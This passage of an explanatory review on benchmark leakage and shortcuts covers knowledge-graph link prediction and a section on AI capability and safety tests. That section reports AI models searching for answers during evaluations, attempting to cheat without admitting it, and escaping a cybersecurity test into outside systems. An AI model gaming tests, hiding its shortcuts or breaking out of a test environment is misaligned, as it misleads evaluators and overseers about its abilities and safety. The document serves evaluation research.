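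The Hits@10 reversal between ComplEx and TransE described earlier needs a similar adjustment, because ComplEx's two scores came from different implementations. The 83.2% on FB15k came from one, and the 42.3% on the cleaned data came from another, which scored 72.7% on FB15k. Using the second implementation for both scores shrinks ComplEx's drop from 40.9 points to 30.4, but the order still reverses.

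Earlier results from the same group are less favourable to TransE. In the 2018 paper, Akrami and colleagues got 20.7% to 45.7% for ComplEx on FB15k-237, depending on whose code they ran, and 42.5% for TransE. Peng and Zhang, who chose both models' settings from the same ranges, again found a reversal. ComplEx led TransE 89.4% to 87.4% on FB15k but trailed it 48.6% to 52.3% on FB15k-237. It seems well established that FB15k inflated ComplEx's scores relative to TransE's, but whether TransE is the better model on clean data depends more on the implementation.

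Akrami and colleagues suspected that the successors of TransE had improved mostly on leaked questions. As evidence, they took the FB15k test triples on which each newer model beat TransE and counted how many had a reverse or duplicate triple in the training set. The shares were between 91% and 95% when judged by Hits@1, but only 78% to 79% for ConvE, RotatE and TuckER when judged by MRR. Because between 70% and 78% of all FB15k test triples have a reverse or duplicate there, the results support the suspicion well for first-place answers but only weakly for improvements in rank generally.

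### Duplicate and Cartesian-product relations

FB15k has another source of redundancy besides inverse relations. Freebase stores a fact with more than two parties, such as a player, a team and a position, as a nameless node linked to each party. FB15k replaces these nodes with direct links between the parties, each named by joining the names of the two original links. About two thirds of its triples are such links.

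Joining links in this way creates near-copies. One relation in FB15k links a football position to the people who play it over their whole careers. Another links it to the people who play it for a particular team. Since most players never change position, 87% of the pairs in one relation also occur in the other, and 97% the other way round. Akrami and colleagues found 84 pairs of duplicate relations in FB15k, and in 80 of them at least one relation came from joined links. They found another 67 pairs in which one relation duplicates the other in reverse.

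They also describe Cartesian-product relations, in which every possible head goes with every possible tail. The "climate" relation, for example, links cities to months. Every city has a climate in every month, so predicting that Tokyo is linked to January is trivial. Freebase also stores Tokyo's average low for January, 34 degrees Fahrenheit, which would be worth predicting, but the joined link leaves it out. They detect such relations by dividing the number of triples by the number of heads times the number of tails, and flag any relation with a result above 0.8.

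For nine relations of this type, predicting every combination gave an average Hits@10 of 98.3%, compared with 96.3% for TransE. Relations of this type affect the overall score less than inverse relations do, because the 142 that Akrami and colleagues identified in FB15k contain only 13,038 of its 592,213 triples. Some are still in FB15k-237, where nobody had looked for them. TransE, ConvE and RotatE each have an MRR of 0.98 on the climate relation in that dataset.

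### What a simple rule can and cannot detect

YAGO3-10 is a larger dataset drawn from a graph based on Wikipedia and WordNet. Dettmers and colleagues recommended it as a replacement for FB15k and WN18 because their inverse model scored only 0.01 on it. Rossi and colleagues took that low score as a sign that YAGO3-10 was free of the leakage in the other two datasets.

YAGO3-10 also has leakage, but it comes from duplicate relations, which link the same entities in the same order, rather than from inverse relations. Two relations, "isAffiliatedTo" and "playsFor", make up 65% of the training triples, and in this dataset they mostly record the same athletes at the same clubs. Akrami and colleagues found a duplicate in the training set for 2,561 of the 5,000 test triples. Their rule ranked the true answer first 51.6% of the time, more often than any embedding model they tried. After they removed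 the redundant triples, ConvE's MRR fell from 0.542 to 0.204.

A simple-rule baseline therefore reliably detects the shortcut it implements, but no others. If a few lines of code match the best models, a high score on that test is not evidence of anything more sophisticated. If the rule fails, only that one shortcut is ruled out. A successful rule also doesn't show that the trained models rely on the same shortcut. Showing that requires splitting the test questions by whether the shortcut applies, as was done with ConvE on FB15k.

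### Is learning inverses legitimate inference?

Peng and Zhang treat inversion as a pattern that a good embedding model should represent, not as a fault in the data. They list it with symmetry, antisymmetry and composition, such as inferring a nationality from a birthplace and the country it is in. On this view FB15k tests a real skill, because the model has to work out from examples which of the 1,345 relations are inverses of each other. DistMult did this so poorly in 2015 that Toutanova and Chen's model of links and frequencies beat it by 27 points. They found DistMult's failure more surprising than their own model's success.

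Recognizing inverse relations is a real skill, but Akrami and colleagues object that the test situation is unrealistic. Freebase received both directions of a fact together, so nobody maintaining it would have needed to predict that James Ivory directed *A Room with a View* from the reversed triple. This is leakage because the reversed triple, which makes the test question easy, would not be available for a fact that was really missing.

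Their argument depends on how people build the graph. A graph merged from several sources may well contain only one direction of many facts, and filling in the other would then be useful. Akrami and colleagues allow that some reverse triples are worth predicting, for instance when two relations merely correlate. But a lookup rule can already predict true inverses, so a high score on them is a poor reason to choose an elaborate model.

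It makes sense to report scores on redundant triples separately from scores on the rest, as Akrami and colleagues recommend doing for Cartesian-product relations. ConvE's overall MRR of 0.698 on FB15k is close to its 0.734 on redundant triples. Someone who wants to predict facts that are actually missing would care more about its 0.454 on the rest.

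## Leaked answers and shortcuts in capability and safety tests

A link-prediction model can find leaked answers only in its training triples. A current AI model may reproduce an answer from its training data, infer it from the way the question is written, or find it during the test. All three usually inflate the model's score, which causes a false alarm on a dangerous-capability test and false reassurance on a safety test. For example, training a model on a safety test's own harmful requests could teach it to refuse those requests and few others.

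### Solutions in the training data

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 public Python projects. In each task, a model receives a description of a bug and the code from before a programmer fixed it. The model must write its own fix, which has to pass tests it cannot see. The original fixes are public, and many developers train their models on these projects.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on this test and advised other developers to stop too. OpenAI first noticed signs of a leak in its own models. GPT-5.2, for instance, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a new parameter with a particular name, which the task description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter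 from a later version of the software. A programmer fixing the bug at the time could not have looked up that version, so this counts as leakage for the same reason as the reversed triples in Freebase.

OpenAI then checked whether other companies' models had the same problem. For every task, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, adapting to their replies. GPT-5 could see the original repair and might have revealed it, so another model checked the worst cases to make sure it had not. All three models could reproduce the original repair, or exact wording from the task, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

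This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI did not publish the share of the 500 tasks that each model could recall, and a model that can recall a repair might have solved the task anyway. The 31 near-impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the test, so if GPT-5.2 solved all of them only because it remembered the answers, memory added about six points to its score, plus an unknown amount on ordinary tasks.

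The same benchmark can also understate a model's ability. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly hidden tests that reject correct repairs. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are therefore faulty, so a model with no inside knowledge should struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Nobody can tell from that score how many points came from memory or how many correct repairs the tests rejected. The rating on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is now "Flawed".

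OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, where its questioning of models had found fewer and milder cases of recall. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the lower of OpenAI's two counts, 27.4% of the tasks were broken, including 4.1% whose tests were too lenient. A model that passed every sound task and every lenient one would score 76.7%, so the best model must have passed some tasks with other faults, such as tests that demand details the description leaves out. It may have remembered the answers or guessed well, or the auditors may have been too harsh.

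OpenAI has used coding tests of this kind in assessing risk. In the February announcement, it calls tracking autonomous software engineering an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. In the later audit, OpenAI says the results inform its deployment and safety decisions, though it names no decision that depended on a SWE-bench score. When such tests are used to assess risk, leaked solutions would make a model look closer to a danger threshold than it is, and overly strict tests would make it look further away.

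The usual remedy is to keep the test private, but *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that this prevents only one of the five kinds of contamination it distinguishes, in which the test items themselves get into the training data. A model may still have read the documents used to write the questions, as GPT-5.2 had apparently read about the later software version. It may have trained on data from after the event it is supposed to predict. It may have seen so many similar questions that it recognizes the pattern, or it may find the answer during the test.

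The purpose of a test determines whether it matters that a model has already read the source documents. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only if it lets a model earn its score without the ability the score is claimed to show. A test of virology knowledge can fairly give credit for facts from published papers, because an attacker could use those facts too. But if a test measures whether a model can discover new software flaws, a flaw the model has read about should not count.

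The easiest check is to ask the model to complete a task's text or solution from its ID alone. A model that can do this has seen the task, but failure doesn't rule that out, because a model may use knowledge that it does not recite on request. A better check is to write new items. OpenAI made a new version of ExploitBench, the cybersecurity test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. According to the software company Anaconda, the new version uses vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, and Astra succeeded on roughly 39% of them within about 75,000 output tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol needed nearly twice as many tokens to reach 11%.

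The fall from 100% to 39% does not measure contamination, since the new items may be harder and the token budgets may differ. A tester could separate difficulty from memory by using an older model, M₀, whose training ended before either set of items became public. The part of the new model's score on the old items that comes from memory is then roughly

[S(M, old items) − S(M, new items)] − [S(M₀, old items) − S(M₀, new items)]

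The second bracket measures how much harder the new items are for M₀, a model that has seen neither set. This measurement fails if M₀ solves almost no items in either set, which is a real risk with hard cybersecurity tasks.

Developers seldom publish enough for readers to judge whether a test was contaminated. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders review 41 documents, 21 from seven organizations and 20 evaluation papers. No document addressed all five kinds of contamination. The coders often disagreed, with a median agreement of 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the audit's more detailed percentages deserve little weight.

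### Answers that can be guessed from the options

Careless writing can give away the answer to a multiple-choice question. The right option may be longer or more carefully qualified than the others, or the wrong ones may be obviously implausible. A model can then pick the right option without knowing the subject.

This matters for WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option biology questions. The questions are harmless in themselves, but experts chose them to stand in for knowledge that would help somebody make a biological weapon. Researchers often use the set to test whether a safeguard has removed such knowledge from a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether removing the relevant documents before training keeps that knowledge out of a model. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The one trained on all the data scored 50%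 on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing gives 25%. For the others, they used a list of keywords to remove 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. These filtered models scored low, and their scores stayed low through up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text.

Shortcuts would blur a result like this. Suppose that any model can answer a share s of the questions from the options alone. On the rest, a model knows the answer to a share k and guesses among four options otherwise. Its expected score is

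s + (1 − s)(k + (1 − k)/4)

| Questions with a shortcut (s) | Model with no biology (k = 0) | Model that knows half (k = 0.5) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% | 62.5% | 37.5 |
| 15% | 36.3% | 68.1% | 31.9 |
| 30% | 47.5% | 73.8% | 26.3 |

The shares are invented, but the bottom row shows how large the problem could be. A model that knew no biology would score close to the 50% of O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model. Both scores in that row overstate what the models know, and the gap between them is too small, so a safeguard that removed all the knowledge would look less effective than it was. Scores can also understate what a model knows, if a safeguard damages its ability to choose among lettered options but leaves the knowledge in place.

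O'Brien and colleagues made two versions of WMDP-Bio to reduce the effect of shortcuts. One, which they call robust, is a subset of the multiple-choice questions. The other uses cloze questions, which the model completes without a list of options to compare.

Testers can easily check for shortcuts in the answer options with an options-only classifier. They remove the questions, train a small program to pick the right answer from the four options, and test it on held-out items. Any score above the 25% expected from guessing can be achieved without reading the question. The inverse rule served the same purpose in link prediction by showing how much of WN18 could be solved by looking up reversed triples. Toutanova and Chen's frequencies-only model is an even closer parallel because it also ignored part of the question.

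The classifier can detect more kinds of shortcut than the inverse rule because nobody has to think of the shortcut beforehand. It can pick up any regularity in the options, including ones the question writers never noticed. It misses clues that depend on the question, such as a rare word that appears in both the question and the right option. Like the inverse rule, it cannot show whether larger models use the same shortcut. To find out, a tester would still have to compare a model's score on the items the classifier gets right with its score on the others.

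If a tester filters a question set by deleting every item the classifier gets right, many sound questions will be lost, because the classifier gets a quarter of the items right by luck. Deleting only the items that three classifiers all get right would lose fewer. If the three guessed independently, they would all be right by luck on only one item in 64, although real classifiers tend to make similar guesses. The classifier should also know no biology, because a strong language model can sometimes spot the only option that is true by itself, and deleting those items would remove questions that do test knowledge.

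Models can sometimes take a shortcut by recognizing the pattern of a whole question. Angulo and colleagues note that models with high scores on newly written word problems often fail when the names or numbers change or an irrelevant clause is added. They recommend choosing such changes before any scoring and reporting scores for both the original and changed problems. A large drop suggests, but does not prove, that the model recognized the pattern.

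Even a multiple-choice test without leaked answers or shortcuts may leave out help that a real user would have. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, as it would be if the model had a search tool. A low score without tools is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe with them. However, if the test allows tools, the model can also search for the answers.

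### Solutions found during a test

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, used an AI tool to search transcripts of its past tests for leaked answers and shortcuts. They distinguish "solution contamination", in which a model gets information that improperly reveals the answer, from exploiting a faulty grader. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, some models had searched the internet for walkthroughs and answers. On SWE-bench Verified, some had looked at newer versions of the code, which contained the fix.

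Successes that came from a leaked solution were rare, making up at least 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts and 0.1% of those for SWE-bench Verified. The tool may have missed some, but on these figures the leak moved CAISI's scores by a fraction of a percentage point, far less than inverse relations moved the scores on FB15k. Other testers have reported larger effects. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, describes a test by Scale AI in which models looked up answers on Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. When Scale AI blocked the site, performance fell by about 15%. NIST does not specify whether that figure covers all the questions or only those with answers on the site, and the problem would be much more serious if it covers all of them.

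A coding task may contain its own solution, even without internet access. Users of SWE-bench Verified found models searching the project's stored history, where they could find information about later versions of the code. Because other testers had published their transcripts, people could work out afterwards how much this had affected the leaderboard. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that CAISI also learned from other testers' transcripts that they ran the benchmark without internet access, while CAISI had been running it with access. CAISI had found no clear rule in the benchmark's documentation.

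CAISI now runs coding tests offline and also suggests deleting solution clues such as project histories. In cybersecurity tests, it lets models install software and visit certain approved websites. This is sensible because real attackers have the internet, and cutting it off entirely could make a dangerous model look harmless. One of CAISI's earlier prompts was too restrictive in this way. It forbade models to look up any further details about a software flaw, although human researchers would normally download and inspect the program's source code. The new rule allows models to use the source code but not published analyses of the flaw.

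Two simple checks find most leaks of this kind. A tester can run the same tasks with and without the suspected source and compare the scores, or read the transcripts to see where each answer came from. CAISI found that its AI reviewers were much more reliable when they could compare against the intended solution. Searching only for copied answers would miss partial help. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes among pages that contain the question and its answer, pages that only give context about the question, and search results that only reveal the benchmark's name.

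Asking a model whether it took a forbidden shortcut is an unreliable way to find out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for such shortcuts in its cybersecurity tests and found attempts by every model it examined. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) lists five models with 475 runs each, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, or about 67 runs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not reliably admit to these attempts and often did not mention them in their reasoning.

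An attempt to cheat inflates a score only if it succeeds and nobody notices. AISI's staff read the transcripts for all its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge none of those results includes a successful cheat. Transcripts are less useful against a model that can break out of the test environment. Angulo and colleagues discuss a case from July 2026 in which models escaped from a cybersecurity test and got into outside systems. Investigators disagree about whether the models reached an answer key, and the transcripts had been tampered with. Such leaks depend on the model and the setup, so benchmark designers cannot rule them out in advance, and Angulo and colleagues want testers to report them for each run.

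### The Zero Energy result and its setup error

Testers can also leave help in the environment by accident. On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months designing, building and securing. AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, without human help and with their cybersecurity safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

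Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake let the models reach more of the internal systems at the outset than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they began as an intruder who already has a foothold. Other test conditions also affected how capable the models looked, though not all in the same direction.

| Condition | Likely effect on how capable the models look |
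|---|---|
| Extra access to internal systems at the start | More capable |
| No security team watching and responding | More capable |
| No internet access | Less capable |
| Smaller than most company networks | Unclear, with fewer ways in but less to search |

Even so, both models started from a foothold inside a hardened network, found a route that nobody had planted and followed it to the end. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the runs are independent, 12 successes in 12 runs imply with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate in this setup is at least 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol provides a rough baseline. It failed, so if it had the same extra access, as Thesis9's account suggests, that access alone was not enough to solve the range. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so its failures do not show that it lacks the ability.

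The result cannot show that either model would have got in from outside. More runs would not help, because every run would have the same fault. Because the test had no defenders, it also cannot show whether the models could have avoided detection or kept their access. The result does not measure progress since April either, when AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed an earlier range in 3 of 10 attempts. That network was small and weakly defended and did have a planted route, and AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is.

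The error matters most for the conclusion AISI drew from the result. OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, and AISI considers its own findings to support that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this level in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or it can plan a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, given only the general aim. AISI relies on the second, but a test that begins inside the network leaves out the first stage of such an attack. The finding is therefore strong evidence that the models can carry out the later stages, but weak evidence that they can carry out the whole attack. The rating could still be right, since OpenAI did its own testing and a real intruder may get a foothold by other means.

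A simple check could have caught the mistake before the first run. A person or a short script can list everything reachable from the starting position and compare the list with the design. AISI plans to fix this in the next version by testing two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. Twelve more runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000 in model use at the median price, though failed runs could take longer and cost more.

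## Filtered ranking and the choice of wrong answers to rank against

Even when no answers have leaked, a link-prediction score depends on which wrong answers the true one is ranked against. Since 2013, researchers have changed this set in several ways. Some changes made scores fairer, and others inflated them.

### Raw and filtered ranking

Many questions in a knowledge graph have more than one right answer. James Ivory directed both *A Room with a View* and *Howards End*, so a model that ranks *Howards End* first and *A Room with a View* second has made no mistake. But if the test answer is *A Room with a View*, raw ranking, which keeps every entity as a candidate, gives the model a rank of 2. Even a perfect model can therefore score badly. If a question has 20 right answers, all in the test set, a perfect model gives them ranks 1 to 20, for a Hits@10 of 50% and an MRR of 0.18.

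Bordes and colleagues called the raw setting "possibly flawed" and proposed filtering as the remedy. Let E be the set of all entities and K the set of all triples in the training, validation and test sets together. For a test triple (h, r, t) with its tail removed, the filtered candidate set is

C = {t} ∪ {e ∈ E : (h, r, e) ∉ K}

The rank of t is 1 plus the number of entities in C that score better than t, with a further rule for tied scores. Questions about the head work the same way. The perfect model now gets rank 1 on all 20 questions.

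Filtering raised every model's Hits@10 on FB15k, but by different amounts:

| Hits@10 on FB15k | Raw | Filtered | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 34.9% | 47.1% | 12.2 |
| RESCAL | 28.4% | 44.1% | 15.7 |
| SME (bilinear) | 31.3% | 41.3% | 10.0 |
| SME (linear) | 30.7% | 40.8% | 10.1 |
| SE | 28.8% | 39.8% | 11.0 |
| LFM | 26.0% | 33.1% | 7.1 |
| TransE without relations | 4.5% | 6.3% | 1.8 |

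RESCAL moved from fifth place to second, passing SE and both versions of SME. Bordes and colleagues wrote that the trends were generally the same in both settings. That is fair for TransE, which came first in both, and for their WordNet data, where all seven models kept the same order. But someone choosing between RESCAL and SME for a graph like Freebase would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two settings.

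The higher, filtered score is the better measure here. With filtered ranking as the reference protocol, TransE's raw score is 12.2 points too low. A rise in scores after a change of protocol therefore doesn't by itself show inflation.

A score is hard to use, however, if nobody says whether it is raw or filtered. Bordes and colleagues also tested TransE on a Freebase extract with a million entities, where its raw Hits@10 was 34.0%. That is close to its raw score of 34.9% on FB15k, but well below its filtered score of 47.1% on the same dataset. Because Bordes and colleagues labelled the setting, readers can compare the two raw scores. Without the label, a reader comparing 34.0% with 47.1% couldn't tell whether the gap came from the larger graph or the change of setting.

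### Facts with dates

The standard filter treats each fact as permanently true or false. Temporal knowledge graphs add a date to each triple, and researchers use them to test whether a model can forecast events. *Search from History and Reason for Future* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2021) shows how the filter fails on such data. A test question asks which country Barack Obama visited on 25 January 2015, and the answer is India. The training set records a visit to Germany on 18 January 2013. Because the filter ignores dates, it finds (Obama, visit, Germany) among the known facts and removes Germany from the candidates. But Germany is a wrong answer for that day in 2015, and ranking it above India should count against the model.

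Han, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Subgraph Reasoning for Forecasting on Temporal Knowledge Graphs*, call the old rule static filtering and replace it with time-aware filtering. For a question about date τ, the new rule removes an entity e only if (h, r, e, τ) is a known fact for that same date, so Germany stays in the list.

Static filtering can give away a large share of the answers. Li and colleagues report that in ICEWS18, a dataset of political events from 2018, 41.2% of training questions have an answer that had already occurred with the same head and relation. Suppose a rule gives every past partner a score of 1 and everyone else 0. On those questions, static filtering removes every past partner except the right answer, which the rule then ranks first. If the test questions resemble the training questions, the rule would have a Hits@1 of about 41% without using dates.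 With time-aware filtering, the best Hits@1 on ICEWS18 in Han and colleagues' comparison was 21.0%, achieved by their own model.

Han and colleagues name three earlier forecasting papers that used static filtering. When they re-ran the model from one of them, CyGNet, its performance dropped significantly. They had also corrected its evaluation code, which did not test the prediction of missing heads, so the drop does not measure the effect of the filter alone.

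Li and colleagues considered static filtering over-optimistic and reported only raw scores, which again penalize a model for naming another country that Obama did visit that day. Both groups used ICEWS18 with the same 373,018 training facts and 49,545 test facts, but their published scores can't be compared because one set is raw and the other uses time-aware filtering.

### True facts missing from the graph

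A filter can remove only the right answers that somebody has recorded. Any other right answer stays in the list and counts as wrong, as it would in an AI test with an incomplete answer key. This is a particular problem for link prediction, because its purpose is to find true facts that are missing from the graph.

Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and Li (2025), in *On Large-Scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion*, estimated the size of the penalty. They took a random 10% sample of each of two large Freebase datasets, trained four models on each sample, and computed the ranks twice. The first filter contained only the facts in the sample, and the second contained those in the full dataset. Using the fuller filter produced a relative increase in MRR of 3.94% to 6.98%. On one dataset, TransE's MRR rose from 0.73 to 0.77. The smaller filter had therefore understated the models'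 performance, though not by much considering that it lacked nine tenths of the recorded facts. The full datasets are also incomplete, so some of the penalty remains.

Missing facts may do more harm to the order of models than to their average scores. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Re-thinking Knowledge Graph Completion Evaluation from an Information Retrieval Perspective*, built a more complete answer key for part of FB15k-237:

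1. They drew 1,023 test triples at random, 5% of the test set.
2. For each one, six models supplied their ten best answers to the head question and to the tail question, which gave 21,469 new triples to judge.
3. A program rejected obvious errors, such as entities of the wrong type, leaving 12,599 triples.
4. Graduate students looked each of these up in sources such as Wikipedia. Two judged every triple, and a third settled disagreements.

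The number of known true triples rose from 1,023 to 2,738. For example, the dataset listed English as a language of European Americans, and the students added Spanish and Danish. An expert who rechecked 200 of the triples agreed with 92% of the labels.

Zhou and colleagues then ranked 13 models by MRR with the old and the new labels. With the new labels, the first-place model fell to eighth, the fourth-place model fell to last, and the twelfth-place model rose to fourth. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and found −0.23. Thirteen models form 78 pairs, so 48 pairs switched order. Only 8 pairs switched order between the full test set and the 5% sample with its original labels.

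Some of this reshuffling may come from the method. The new true triples improved the filter and also became test questions. Each one is in the test because at least one of six models had ranked it in its top ten. All six are among the 13 models compared, so the new questions should favour them over the other seven. Zhou and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that the new labels had changed the mix of relations, by showing that restoring the original mix hardly altered the result.

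They recommend also reporting a version of the MRR that counts each question once, using its best-ranked right answer. This version was less sensitive to the added labels, but about 32 of the 78 pairs still switched. The order of closely matched models on FB15k-237 is therefore not very reliable, even though their scores may be only slightly too low.

### Sampled candidates

Ranking every entity in a large graph is slow. In *Are We Wasting Time?*, Cornell, Karlgren and colleagues (2024) needed about 26 minutes for one full evaluation on ogbl-wikikg2, a Wikidata dataset with 2.5 million entities. To save time, many researchers rank the true answer against a random sample of entities. The usual protocol for ogbl-wikikg2 uses 500 candidates for the head and 500 for the tail, and some recent papers on other datasets still use as few as 50.

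Sampling removes most of the rivals that would have beaten the true answer. If R of the N wrong candidates score better than the true answer, a random sample of n candidates contains on average

nR / N

of them. Suppose that 200 entities out of 14,541, the size of FB15k-237, score better than the true answer. In a full ranking it comes 201st and fails Hits@10 badly. Against 50 random rivals, it expects only 50 × 200 / 14,540, or about 0.7, above it. It comes first about half the time, and the chance that it misses the top ten is around one in a billion. Against 500 rivals it would expect 6.9 above it, and against 1,000 it would expect 13.8. In a graph the size of ogbl-wikikg2, an answer in 5,001st place expects just one better rival among 500.

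Cornell and colleagues found that full ranking gave results up to 40 percentage points lower than random sampling did. They also compared the two methods throughout training, using samples of 10% of the entities on most datasets. On FB15k-237, sampling changed the MRR by an average of 0.213 to 0.228, depending on the model. The largest average error, 0.307, was for TransE on the small dataset CoDEx-S. Errors this large are comparable to the entire MRR of many models on FB15k-237, where ConvE scored about 0.3.

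The inflation varies between models. On FB15k, the average error was 0.212 for TransE and 0.074 for ComplEx. This is probably because an answer already in first place cannot move up, so sampling raises the score less for a model that ranks many answers first. Sampling thus narrows the gap between strong and weak models, and chance variation in the sample can then put them in the wrong order. On FB15k-237, the sampled and full rankings of the models had an average Kendall's τ of 0.72, so about one pair of models in seven was in the wrong order.

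Random samples are still useful for deciding when to stop training. For most models, the sampled MRR rose and fell almost exactly with the full MRR as training progressed. But the sampled MRR should not appear in a results table beside full-ranking scores.

### Easy and hard wrong answers

Most randomly chosen wrong answers are also implausible. When the question asks for somebody's birthplace, a random entity is likely to be a film or a profession. Cornell and colleagues used a simple count of which roles entities fill to look for combinations of entity and role that almost never occur. This excluded about 4 million combinations in FB15k-237, or 58.4% of the total, and only four of those excluded appeared in a recorded fact. One of the four came from an error in the dataset, which lists a gender for the month of August.

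The same count can produce a better sample. An entity scores highly as a possible tail of "lives in" if it fills other roles that often go with that one, such as being somebody's birthplace. Cornell and colleagues drew candidates according to these scores. On ogbl-wikikg2, sampling about 2% of the entities gave an accurate estimate in around 20 seconds. In their comparison over the course of training, the average error in the MRR was 0.002 with this method, against 0.094 for a random sample of the same maximum size. The error therefore depends on how researchers choose the sample as well as on its size. The method needs entities to have distinct types, so they exclude graphs such as WordNet, where every entity is a word sense.

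The choice of wrong answers matters just as much in triple classification, where a model labels individual triples true or false. Researchers usually make the false triples by inserting random entities. Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2020) compared these with harder ones in *Revisiting Evaluation of Knowledge Base Completion Models*. For each true triple, they looked for the highest-scoring false triple that could be made by replacing the right answer with an entity of a different type. This restriction made it very unlikely that the new triple was a true fact missing from the graph.

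| Accuracy on FB15k-237 | Random false triples | Hard false triples |
|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 95.2% | 47.6% |
| RotatE | 94.4% | 49.1% |
| TuckER | 77.6% | 57.4% |

The order of the three models reversed. Neither column gives the accuracy a user should expect. Random false triples are too easy, while the hard ones come from the models' worst mistakes and make the models look less reliable than they would be on ordinary candidates. A fair test would use the false triples that a particular application is likely to produce.

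### Degree bias

Wrong answers can also be too easy because they involve obscure entities. Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, using graphs whose links have no labels, such as friendship networks. The usual test for these graphs hides some links, draws an equal number of unlinked pairs at random, and asks the model to tell the two groups apart. The metric is the AUC, the probability that the model scores a hidden link higher than an unlinked pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

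The two groups differ in a way that has nothing to do with who is linked to whom. A node's degree is its number of links. Somebody with 100 friends appears in 100 links, so a random draw of links is 100 times as likely to include that person as somebody with one friend. A random draw of nodes, which supplies the unlinked pairs, includes both equally often. If p(k) is the share of nodes with degree k and ⟨k⟩ is the average degree, the share of nodes with degree k among the ends of the hidden links is

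k · p(k) / ⟨k⟩

A method can exploit this by multiplying the degrees of the two nodes and ignoring everything else about the graph. Aiyappa and colleagues tested this degree-only score and 25 other methods on 90 graphs. The degree-only score had an average AUC of 0.83 and ranked 13th of the 26.

They also calculated the theoretical AUC of the degree-only score. Suppose that degrees follow a log-normal distribution, so their logarithms are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that the degrees of linked nodes are otherwise unrelated. Nodes picked by following links then have an average log degree σ² higher than nodes picked at random. The logarithm of the degree-only score is the sum of two nodes' log degrees, so it averages 2σ² higher for a hidden link than for an unlinked pair, and the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 2σ. The AUC is therefore Φ(σ), where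 Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. It is 0.5 when all nodes have the same degree, 0.84 when σ is 1 and 0.98 when σ is 2, so a high AUC means less on a graph with more unequal degrees.

Aiyappa and colleagues correct this by drawing the unlinked pairs with the same bias. They list every node as many times as it has links, draw pairs from that list, and discard any that are linked. On this test, the degree-only score fell to 0.54 and ranked last. Among graph neural networks, GCN rose from 14th to 2nd and GIN fell from 9th to 20th.

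Degree can be a valid clue, since popular people often do make more new friends. Whether the credit a method gets for using degree is an artifact depends on the task the test is meant to represent. Aiyappa and colleagues compared both tests with a recommendation task, in which each method had to name the 50 most likely partners for every node. The corrected test's ranking of the methods was closer to the recommendation task's ranking, which is a good reason to prefer the corrected test for evaluating recommendation.

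Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity*, reported this result in September 2026 and repeated the experiment on eight networks. They were proposing a method of their own, which takes an existing score based on shared neighbours and adjusts it for how dominant the two nodes are in the network. Their design separates the number of unlinked pairs from the way they are drawn:

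| Average AUC | All unlinked pairs | Random sample | Degree-matched sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree only | 0.7736 | 0.7725 | 0.5078 |
| Existing score (RA) | 0.9215 | 0.9218 | 0.8534 |
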